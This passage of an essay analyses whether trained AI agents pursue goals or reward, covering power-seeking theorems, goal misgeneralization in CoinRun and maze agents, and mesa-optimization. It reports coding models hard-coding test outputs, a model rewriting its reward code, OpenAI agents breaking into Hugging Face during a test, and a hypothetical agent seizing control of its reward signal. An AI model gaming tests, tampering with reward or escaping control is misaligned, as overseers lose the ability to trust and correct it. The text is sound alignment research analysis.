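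This is an improvement because it replaces "the policy is optimal" with a property that one could test on a training procedure. But the test would have to cover the situations that matter, since developers may be able to redirect a model at will on its training tasks and have much less control over what it does elsewhere. The theorem also still counts parameter settings without showing which ones developers will choose. Turner later came to regard theorems about optimal policies as a poor guide to trained systems, though he stood by the 2022 paper.

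The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such results fall well short of the conclusion people want from them, because an agent may have some reason to keep its options open without pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In the example, the agent that goes right takes nothing from anyone. To derive a threat from the example, we would have to add other people to the model and show that the larger set of options comes at their expense.

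J. Dmitri Gallow's results in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) are more mixed. Using decision theory, he finds that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or allow more choices later. He finds no such bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself, which are also on the standard list of dangerous subgoals, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Even a real bias can predict very little. If an agent chooses among 99 branches, one leading to two rooms and the others to one room each, and every room is equally likely to be the best, then the branch with two rooms is twice as likely to be optimal as any other, but its probability is only 2%.

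Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He agrees that the idea may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. Whether a particular AI system has such a chance depends on its abilities and surroundings, and whether it would act on that chance depends on how training has shaped it.

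## Reward-trained agents in coin and maze games

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward, and textbooks often summarise this by saying that the agent learns to maximise reward. That summary easily leads to the further claim that the trained agent wants reward, which is about what happens inside the agent. A single update in a very simple case shows how much this claim adds to the description of training.

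### One update on a two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers. Take a policy that consists of one adjustable number θ, called a logit, and pulls the left lever with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. The policy happens to pull left, and the machine pays a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, which is a common kind of reinforcement learning algorithm, then changes θ by

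learning rate × reward × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. For the left lever this is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises by 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. A second rewarded pull of the same lever would add another 0.38 to θ and bring p to about 0.71. If the machine had paid nothing, θ would have stayed where it was.

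Reward is a factor in the update, but after the first pull the policy is a single number, 0.5, and nothing in it represents reward. If we stop training and the left lever then stops giving reward, the policy will still pull it 62% of the time.

Other algorithms do represent reward inside the agent. A program could estimate each lever's reward by keeping a running average of what it has paid, then pull the lever with the higher estimate. If only the left lever pays, both programs can end up pulling left almost every time. The as-if claim that they maximize reward therefore fits both, although only the second compares expected rewards.

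The bandit therefore shows that training on reward can produce a policy that doesn't represent reward, but not how often larger systems do represent it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Whether a capable agent would pursue its reward

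That objection was aimed at Alexander Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems and argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. On his account, reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active just before each press concern rubbish, bins and grippers, so training strengthens those. The robot may understand that the button causes reward and still have no tendency to press it.

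Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner doubted that it should therefore produce agents that seek reward. By the same argument, most people would aim to pass on their genes, since evolution selected humans for doing so, and most people don't. Training also selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward, as the right-hand edge accompanied the exit in the corridor.

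Part of the dispute comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as target states from goals as success metrics and applies the distinction to Turner's claim. Reward is clearly the success metric in training, but that doesn't settle whether the trained agent also steers towards reward as a target state. Once training has ended, the agent's target state can differ completely from the success metric.

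*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about sufficiently advanced agents. In an article for The Decoder, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well, that reward equals the number on the box and that reward equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so from then on the agent should maximize the number the camera reads. The surest way to do that is to take control of everything that might ever interfere with the camera.

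Cohen went through the assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and plan rationally when it is unsure which is right. It must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. The experiment must sacrifice little reward, and taking control must be possible. Cohen exempts a chess program because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games. It is also hard to see how pawn moves could test the difference.

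This argument assumes an agent that already chooses its actions by how much reward it expects from them. Turner doubts this claim about the agent's mechanism. The policy that pulls left 62% of the time has no hypotheses to test. Cohen responds to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and selects only on what really happens. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved to take advantage of them, but a training algorithm with a good model of the world can simulate similar opportunities in advance and discard policies that would miss them.

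This is a fair point about future algorithms, but it depends on what the imagined situations contain and how the algorithm scores them. As long as reward and task coincide, a policy that tracks the task does exactly as well as one that tracks reward. Training favours reward-seeking only if it includes real or imagined cases where tampering increases reward, and counts them as successes.

### Models that write about their graders

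In 2022, Turner assumed that an agent would acquire other aims long before it knew what reward was. He admits he overlooked that language models learn about reward, graders and cheating from text before their reinforcement learning starts. They may therefore have thoughts about reward from the beginning, which training could then strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself.

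By 2025, developers often saw coding models make tests pass without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted high reward. Turner lists several readings of such remarks. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what people write about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. The transcript would be the same in all four cases. The evaluation organisation METR judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, which leaves similar readings open.

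Turner classifies a model that fakes passing tests as gaming its specification, which he distinguishes from pursuing reward. That distinction is less clear than he suggests, because in 2022 he defined a reward optimizer by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A model that hard-codes outputs gets its reward and leaves the task undone, so it at least partly meets that definition, unless we say that its task was to pass the tests. Turner's newer criteria are stricter. They require the model to prefer reward in more than 70% of varied cases after ordinary training, and to try to influence the reward signal itself.

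One earlier experiment came close to testing this. In 2024, Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence that the model had no settled drive to raise its reward, but weak evidence about models that have since had far more reinforcement learning.

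### The moved coin

Small game-playing agents are easier to experiment on because researchers can separate the reward from the things that usually accompany it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. Training used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps, so the agent could not succeed by memorising sequences of moves.

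The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills under a distribution shift but gets little reward and appears to optimize something other than what its training rewarded.

A success rate alone would have hidden much of this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels by bumping into it. The paper suggests that the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come from being better at staying alive. The coin may still have a small influence, because Langosco's agent missed it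 less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would be expected to.

The effect is easy to remove once a developer knows about it. When Langosco's group placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the moved coin far more reliably. Rohin Shah and others replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But a developer has to notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end before thinking to move it, and a complicated task may contain a great many such correlations.

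Another experiment bears on whether the agent wants reward. The training method uses an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions guide the actor's training. Across 950 images, Langosco's group found that the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, with or without a coin in view. The critic's predictions therefore depended on the end wall. The group then made the wall permeable. If the actor sought the situations where the critic predicted most reward, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

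So this agent contains an estimate of future reward, but the estimate doesn't guide its actions. I think this is better evidence against the claim that it wants reward than its ignoring the coin, because an agent could want reward and be mistaken about where to find it.

It remains unclear what the actor computes instead. A fixed tendency to move right, with learned reflexes for pits and enemies, would explain the results, but so would a planner that works out routes to the furthest point on the right. The permeable wall is evidence against a planner that aims for the wall, but not against this one. "Move right" is the agent's behavioural objective, which is what its behaviour appears to optimize, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A level where the agent must first go a long way left to get further right would help distinguish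 the tendency from the planner.

### Cheese in the maze

Langosco's group also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of Langosco's maze networks. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

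They began with behaviour, in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps. If the network were planning by comparing route lengths, its choice should not depend on that distance, which ignores walls. The finding fits a network that responds to cheese when it appears close by in the image.

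About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. To test them, they used a form of activation patching, replacing the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels affect the move mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they carry something else as well.

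The researchers could also steer the network by editing its activations. When they set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, to +5.5, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Control was only partial. To measure it, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target. In small mazes, this per-step figure averaged 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At 0.647 a step, the network has about a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

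Turner, a co-author of the maze paper, describes another kind of edit, in which the team recorded the network's activations for the same maze with and without cheese. They subtracted the second set from the first and called the difference a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector as the network ran, the network ignored the cheese. A similar "top-right vector" drew it towards that corner.

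Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but the channels may only hold information about where the cheese is. If the pin on a walker's map is moved, the walker ends up in the wrong place without having changed their mind about where to go. Setting an activation in channel 55 is like moving the pin. Subtracting the cheese vector is like erasing it, since the vector is defined as the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the network's activations. Neither edit shows that the network has separate parts for what it seeks and where things are, and a network could work without that separation.

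The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that the network "has the goal of reaching cheese". The position of the cheese influences the network's moves through activations that researchers can find and change, and the influence is stronger when the cheese is near. The network also tends to move towards the top right, and this tendency often overrides the influence of the cheese. No result here shows that it generates routes and compares them. The distances and the top-right tendency are a better guide to its path in a new maze than the claim that it has a goal.

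### Scoring behaviour against a goal

One could try to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of arguing over each agent separately. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a behavioural measure in 2024. As Rajcic and Søgaard define it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimizes that function.

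Imagine a mouse at a junction with cheese on the left. The yardstick is a coin toss, which gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The rival prediction comes from a softened maximizer, which picks option a with probability q(a) proportional to e^(βU(a)). Here U(a) is the utility of the option and β sets how strongly the maximizer favours better ones. If the mouse takes option a with probability p(a), the score for n options is the highest value that any choice of β gives to

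Σ p(a) × log₂(n × q(a)).

If the mouse goes left 90% of the time, the best-fitting maximizer does too, and the score is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

The same calculation works for the corridor program that always outputs "right". If the exit is always on the right, the program scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching the exit and 1 bit for the goal of reaching the right-hand edge. If the exit is on the left in half the maps, the program moves towards it only half the time, so its score for the exit drops to 0 while its score for the edge stays at 1. The measure can therefore identify the better description once the exit's position varies. It gives the same score to this fixed rule and to a planner that seeks the right-hand edge, which is correct because it measures only whether a program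 behaves as if it had a goal.

Langosco and colleagues had built a related comparison into their definition of goal misgeneralization. They compared how likely a path was under an agent with some goal and under a "device", a table of reactions. In a grid world, a path to the goal's old location came out millions of times more likely under the agent hypothesis. But the researchers had scripted these paths as shortest routes, and their devices could react only to the type of cell in front of them. The result showed that goals fitted the paths better than tables of that kind, but a richer table might have done better.

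### Reading goal-directedness off activations

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera looked inside the network instead. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had been trained with a sparse objective, which gives reward in few situations, or a dense one, which gives it in many. The premise linking this to goal-directedness is that sparse training produces goal-directed models, roughly because a model that gets no reward until it reaches a particular place has to be aiming for that place.

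CoinRun shows why the premise needs support. Its reward is very sparse, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, yet training may have produced only a tendency to move right and avoid obstacles. A classifier of this sort could correctly identify how a network was trained and still be wrong about whether it pursues a goal.

### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard think that neither approach measures an objective property. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and other models would give other scores.

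Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples do little to undermine the behavioural measure. In one, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good for obtaining cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. But the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese then predicts its moves no better than chance, so the formula gives 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the 0 but object that it is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally cheese-directed. That seems harmless, since all behaviour scores 0. They also mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to estimate a system's abilities first and then compare its behaviour with the best use of those abilities, which would help with systems that fail for lack of skill.

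Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to eat, and the behaviour seen so far may fit all three descriptions. An experiment can sometimes decide between descriptions. Langosco's group trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But "yellow thing" can be divided into more specific descriptions, and no series of experiments can test every possible one.

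This makes the score relative to a utility function and a set of situations, but not a matter of opinion. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, anyone who uses the two corridor maps and the goal of reaching the exit will get 0 for the fixed rule. Rajcic and Søgaard do rule out a single figure for how goal-directed a system is in general, with no goal or situations specified. They allow that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

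The measure is hard to apply in practice when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This limits where the measure can be used, which matters for AI systems that work alongside people and other AI systems. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, this practical difficulty is weak evidence about whether there is anything to measure.

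They argue against the internal approach, saying that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different means and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

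Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from their experiment that networks do not encode goals directly, though they concede that their classifiers may be at fault. The experiment supports less than this. Raw weights are a much worse place to look for goals than the activations Xu and Rivera used, because one can shuffle the units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing anything it computes. Two networks that do the same job can therefore have very different lists of weights. Sorting points into two classes is also a weak example of having a goal.

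The maze network is some evidence against that conclusion, since 11 of its channels track the cheese and editing them redirects the agent. But people found those channels by eye, in one network, knowing what to look for. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the work to an agent with several targets and found that its network selected them by spatial gating rather than through specialised channels. In spatial gating, strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects the items. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained only on networks with cheese channels to recognise this one.

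## The definition of a mesa-optimizer

A network that generates plans and compares them is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. None of the experiments on the coin and maze agents showed a network doing this. The argument about mesa-optimizers starts from a system's internal procedure, at Marr's algorithmic level, whereas the coherence theorems start from an agent's choices. The argument therefore needs reasons to think that training produces networks with this procedure.

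### Optimized for something, or optimizing for it

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, so observing its inputs and outputs isn't enough to tell.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of something that was optimized but is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't compare ways of doing so. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs. Trained networks can be like the cap. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the finished classifier generally runs no optimization of its own.

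Training is a search through possible settings of the weights, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces also runs a search, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and is used as the opposite of "meta". The term applies to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. One reader objected that a network might use search machinery both to predict other agents and to make plans, in which case it contains an optimizer but isn't one. The definition is unclear about a network that searches during some minor subtask but picks its moves by other means.

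### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses to choose between networks. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a network's own search uses to choose between outputs, so a network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective. Any system can have a *behavioural objective*, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. An example is the CoinRun agent's "move right".

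The base objective for all four programs in the corridor was to reach the exit. The edge-seeking planner has the mesa-objective of reaching the rightmost cell, and the fixed rule has no mesa-objective. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. This is another example of Shah's all-purpose utility function.

The paper gives an example of two mesa-objectives that training can't distinguish. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the light. A network that searches for ways to get light and a network that searches for ways to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The delay before each reward does show that the light is rewarded, not the press. But training scores only what the networks do, so it doesn't favor either one. If somebody later connects the lamp to a different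 switch, the two networks will behave differently.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push the world coherently in an unsafe direction, and they assume that search provides enough structure for this. In a footnote they call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. This leaves a gap in the argument even for a network that certainly searches, because a planner whose criterion changed every few minutes would search constantly without pushing the world in any consistent direction.

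Humans may be an example of this. Someone may set out to start a family and then decide to devote their life to public service. A commenter on the paper thought that trained systems might likewise have broad abilities that work in new domains, without consisting of "two clean parts", an objective and a set of capabilities. Such systems would have no single mesa-objective from which to predict their behaviour.

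Even when a system has cleanly separated parts, an observer who sees only some of them can mistake its objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described a maze program to Hubinger. A variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and a function named "my_maximizer" actually minimizes whatever it receives. The program finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it seeks the longest. Hubinger replied that its objective is the negative of the labelled one. Similarly, a probe that found path length in a network's activations would not show whether the network was minimizing or maximizing it.

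### Search as a way to handle new situations

Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers because they expected them mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their main argument is about when the work of finding good actions happens. They measure this work in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024.

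Suppose that training can supply P bits of work, and that the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search in any situation costs training f(x) bits. Training spreads whatever is left over the N situations, so each of them receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible. Only the first term shrinks as N grows, because the network can apply all of its search to the situation it is actually in.

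For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose each bit of search ability uses 100 of them. With ten situations, a network without search gets 100 bits of tuning in each, while a network that puts everything into search gets only 10. With a thousand situations, tuning alone supplies 1 bit per situation and search still supplies 10. The two are equal at a hundred situations, where one bit of search ability uses as much of P as one bit of tuning for every situation.

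The linking premise is that real situations need different policies, and that learning to search is about equally hard however many situations there are. Both parts are doubtful. The fixed rule "go right" works in every corridor with the exit at the right-hand end, so N is effectively 1 for that rule. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of the paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. Another reader said that a useful search needs built-in knowledge of its domain, since many problems are hard in general but easy once one knows their special structure. One author agreed that the difficulty of search varies, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much search they require.

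For search to work in new situations, the system must also be able to tell which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. The paper's leading example was AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi using a tree search that its programmers wrote. They also supplied the exact rules of each game, so the search always worked from a correct picture of the board. The systems that learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no such built-in search, and a commenter argued that most of the work of finding good actions had happened during training. One author estimated that AlphaZero's network without the tree search plays chess at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. Finding out whether networks like this search internally requires experiments on their activations.

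Storing answers takes few resources when the same positions keep coming up, but search takes fewer when most positions are new and the system can work out what follows from them. Two versions of a game invented by one reader show the difference. In the first, two players take turns adding A or B to a string of text, and after each turn a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string. The first bit of the result after ten turns decides who wins. The scrambling leaves no pattern for a rule of thumb to exploit, while a search has only 1,024 sequences to try. But if the game always starts from the same string, a player has to move in just 1,023 positions, so a table of the right moves is small too. The second version has one player and starts from a random string. No table could cover all the starting points, so search has a clear advantage.

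### Search as a short program

Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of the correct turns through a maze gets longer with the maze, while a program that can find a path through any maze stays the same length. If the path passes 5,000 junctions with two ways to go at each, the list takes 5,000 bits and a 2,000-bit search program would be shorter, but if it passes only 500, the list is shorter. Strong pressure towards short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training involved only one long maze.

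This argument assumes that the shortest program that does the job is one that searches, but mazes are a counterexample. A program that always follows the wall on its left will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall. It is very short and never compares routes. If training also rewards short routes, the wall-follower does badly because it walks into dead ends, and search becomes a better option. In general, search is a good way to shorten a program when there is a simple test for a good answer but no simple rule for producing one. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, simple rules are enough for perfect play.

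Short programs can also be slow. Trying every possible continuation is among the simplest ways to play perfect chess, but no computer could finish it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers, since it favors networks that learn useful rules during training over networks that search when they run. A network with a fixed number of layers has limited time for each output, but it has more if it can store intermediate results and return to them, as language models do when they write out steps before answering. Hubinger and colleagues also expect larger networks to be more capable of search. One reader, however, suspected that a network that searches might stop if its developers made it larger, because it would have room for more rules of thumb.

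Training may also be unable to reach a network that performs search. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and part of a search procedure may be no better than none. A mesa-optimizer could be the best possible solution and still never appear if every path to it passes through networks that perform worse.

The paper also argues, more speculatively, that systems that predict human behaviour have to reason about optimization and might reuse the same machinery to optimize. One commenter replaced optimization with photosynthesis in the argument and pointed out that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise. The argument is stronger when the task is to produce human-like judgments, because copying human reasoning closely enough might mean carrying it out.

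### The intentional stance

A commenter on the paper's introductory post accepted that a network's objective could differ from the training objective, but doubted that it matters whether the objective exists inside the network. The commenter appealed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, the best way to guess a chess computer's next move is usually to look for a good move, not to trace its circuits. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts what it does.

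A tree behaves as if it were trying to catch as much sunlight as it can, and this description helps us predict how it will grow. The commenter said that on Dennett's view it doesn't matter whether the tree or the evolution that produced it did the computing. The commenter also denied that the mesa-objective is a better guide under distribution shift, because a behavioural objective may still predict well in new situations and a mesa-objective may not. For example, an agent might plan with a model of its surroundings that makes sense only in situations like those in training. In other situations it would still search for high reward, but its plans would go wrong.

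One of the paper's authors replied that any description of a system as an agent with an objective fails somewhere, and that knowing the mechanism lets you predict where. If the system uses an internal evaluation to choose its actions, you can expect the description to fail where that evaluation is badly connected to the rest of the system, as with the agent that has a poor model of its surroundings. "It looks as if it optimizes X" doesn't help you predict this, because it leaves out what makes the description work. The author was not sure that this rebuttal succeeds.

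The reply is right about mechanisms that somebody has found. If we knew that the exit-seeking planner consists of a map-reader and a route-finder, and that the map-reader was trained only on five-cell corridors, we would test the map-reader on longer corridors before trusting the program there. But if we only assume that a network contains some planner, we have nothing comparable to test. Another commenter thought that calling a network a mesa-optimizer is itself taking a stance, because the network's units carry no labels and may fit several useful descriptions. The dispute over modular addition raised the same problem.

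### DQN and PPO agents

The commenter's other example was the deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning agent that learns to estimate the future reward each available action will lead to and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The commenter saw no active search in it. The author was less sure, since a DQN does compare its options by a score.

Suppose that reaching the exit of the corridor gives a reward of 1, and that every further move before the reward reduces its value by 10%. With the exit in cell 5 and the token in cell 3, a well-trained DQN assigns 0.9 to "right" and about 0.73 to "left", so it goes right. It scores candidate moves by a criterion and chooses the highest, which literally meets the definition. But it doesn't have to simulate any route to do this, because training may have stored both numbers.

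PPO, or proximal policy optimization, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The author thought one might call a DQN agent an optimizer without calling a PPO agent one, but admitted being confused about the case. The commenter agreed that PPO would have been a better example of an agent without search. The two are hard to distinguish because a PPO network also gives each action a number, and we can have it always take the action with the highest number. But the numbers mean different things. We can check a DQN's estimate of 0.9 against the reward that follows, whereas a PPO agent's numbers only have to produce good choices. If we count every comparison of numbers as search, nearly every network that selects an action is an optimizer, and the definition no longer separates networks that plan from networks that follow stored habits.

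### Why Hubinger kept a definition by mechanism

On AXRP, Filan put a related challenge to Hubinger. Training selects networks mostly by their behavior, so it might be easier to predict that they will behave as optimizers than to predict what is inside them. Hubinger agreed about the selection but argued that many networks behave identically in training, and which of them we get depends on other biases of the training process, such as a bias toward simple networks. Because those biases act on internals, estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires knowing what one looks like inside and how simple it is.

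This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but Hubinger's example doesn't show why search in particular matters. He imagines mazes with a green arrow at the end. When the developers put the arrow somewhere else, one network goes to the arrow and another to the end of the maze. A network that heads for anything green by stored reflexes would make the same mistake as one that plans a route to it.

Hubinger also conceded that the definition doesn't cover every model that might be concerning. He guessed that OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2, was mostly a collection of rules of thumb. It clearly had the behavioural objective of winning, but he doubted it had a coherent mesa-objective. When asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, he said he had no idea, though he guessed most at the time were not.

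### Optimization without search

If systems without search can also be a cause for concern, a definition of optimization that includes them would help. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization process. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and output the best. A control process follows only one path through the world, and every action along it has consequences. The main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formulas, without comparing plans. The search-based definition from 2019 excludes such a missile, even though the missile represents its target. A chess program is a controller that uses selection, because it plays one real game and evaluates many possible moves to choose each move it makes.

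Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A co-author of the mesa-optimization paper agreed in the comments. Speaking only for themselves, this co-author had favoured writing about selection because a searching system should keep choosing high-scoring options when its input is very unfamiliar, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument. Because behaviour causes the harm, they would have preferred a definition based on behaviour alone, but the group had not found one.

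Alex Flint (2020) offers a definition of that kind in *The ground of optimization*. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

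A tree counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition because it grows towards its full size from a seed or sapling and can recover from losing branches or even its trunk. Flint points out that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. He therefore asks whether a whole system optimizes rather than which component is the optimizer.

The two definitions disagree in both directions:

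| System | Searches against a represented objective | Returns to its target after disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no |
| Ball in a valley | no | yes, from a few kinds |
| Tree | no | yes, from many kinds |
| Missile that steers by formulas | no | yes, while it can sense the target |
| Route planner with a false map | yes | no |

The planner in the last row compares routes well, but the routes don't exist, so it doesn't reach its destination. Evidence of search is therefore not evidence of successful steering, or vice versa.

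Flint also asks whether a tiny physical change would send the system to a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another room, while no tiny change will make a ball roll to another part of the valley. Passing this test suggests that the system stores its target somewhere, but doesn't show that it searches, since turning a thermostat's dial also changes its target. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, still treats a formal definition as a core research problem. It adds that even with a correct definition, we might not be able to tell in practice whether a given system qualifies, so the group is also looking for workable tests.

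### Risk arguments that need only behaviour

Goal misgeneralization doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. The CoinRun agent ran competently past the coin, and it would have lost the reward whether or not it planned its route. If a system that controlled something important failed in the same way, the harm could be serious even if the system did no internal search.

We can also restate part of the worry about shutdown in Flint's terms. People will want AI systems that achieve their targets despite many kinds of disturbance, and an attempt to switch the system off is also a disturbance. This version assumes nothing about what the system wants, but it does assume that robustness to ordinary obstacles extends to human intervention. Robustness is often specific to certain kinds of disturbance, as with a tree that can regrow after somebody cuts it down but does nothing to prevent the cutting.

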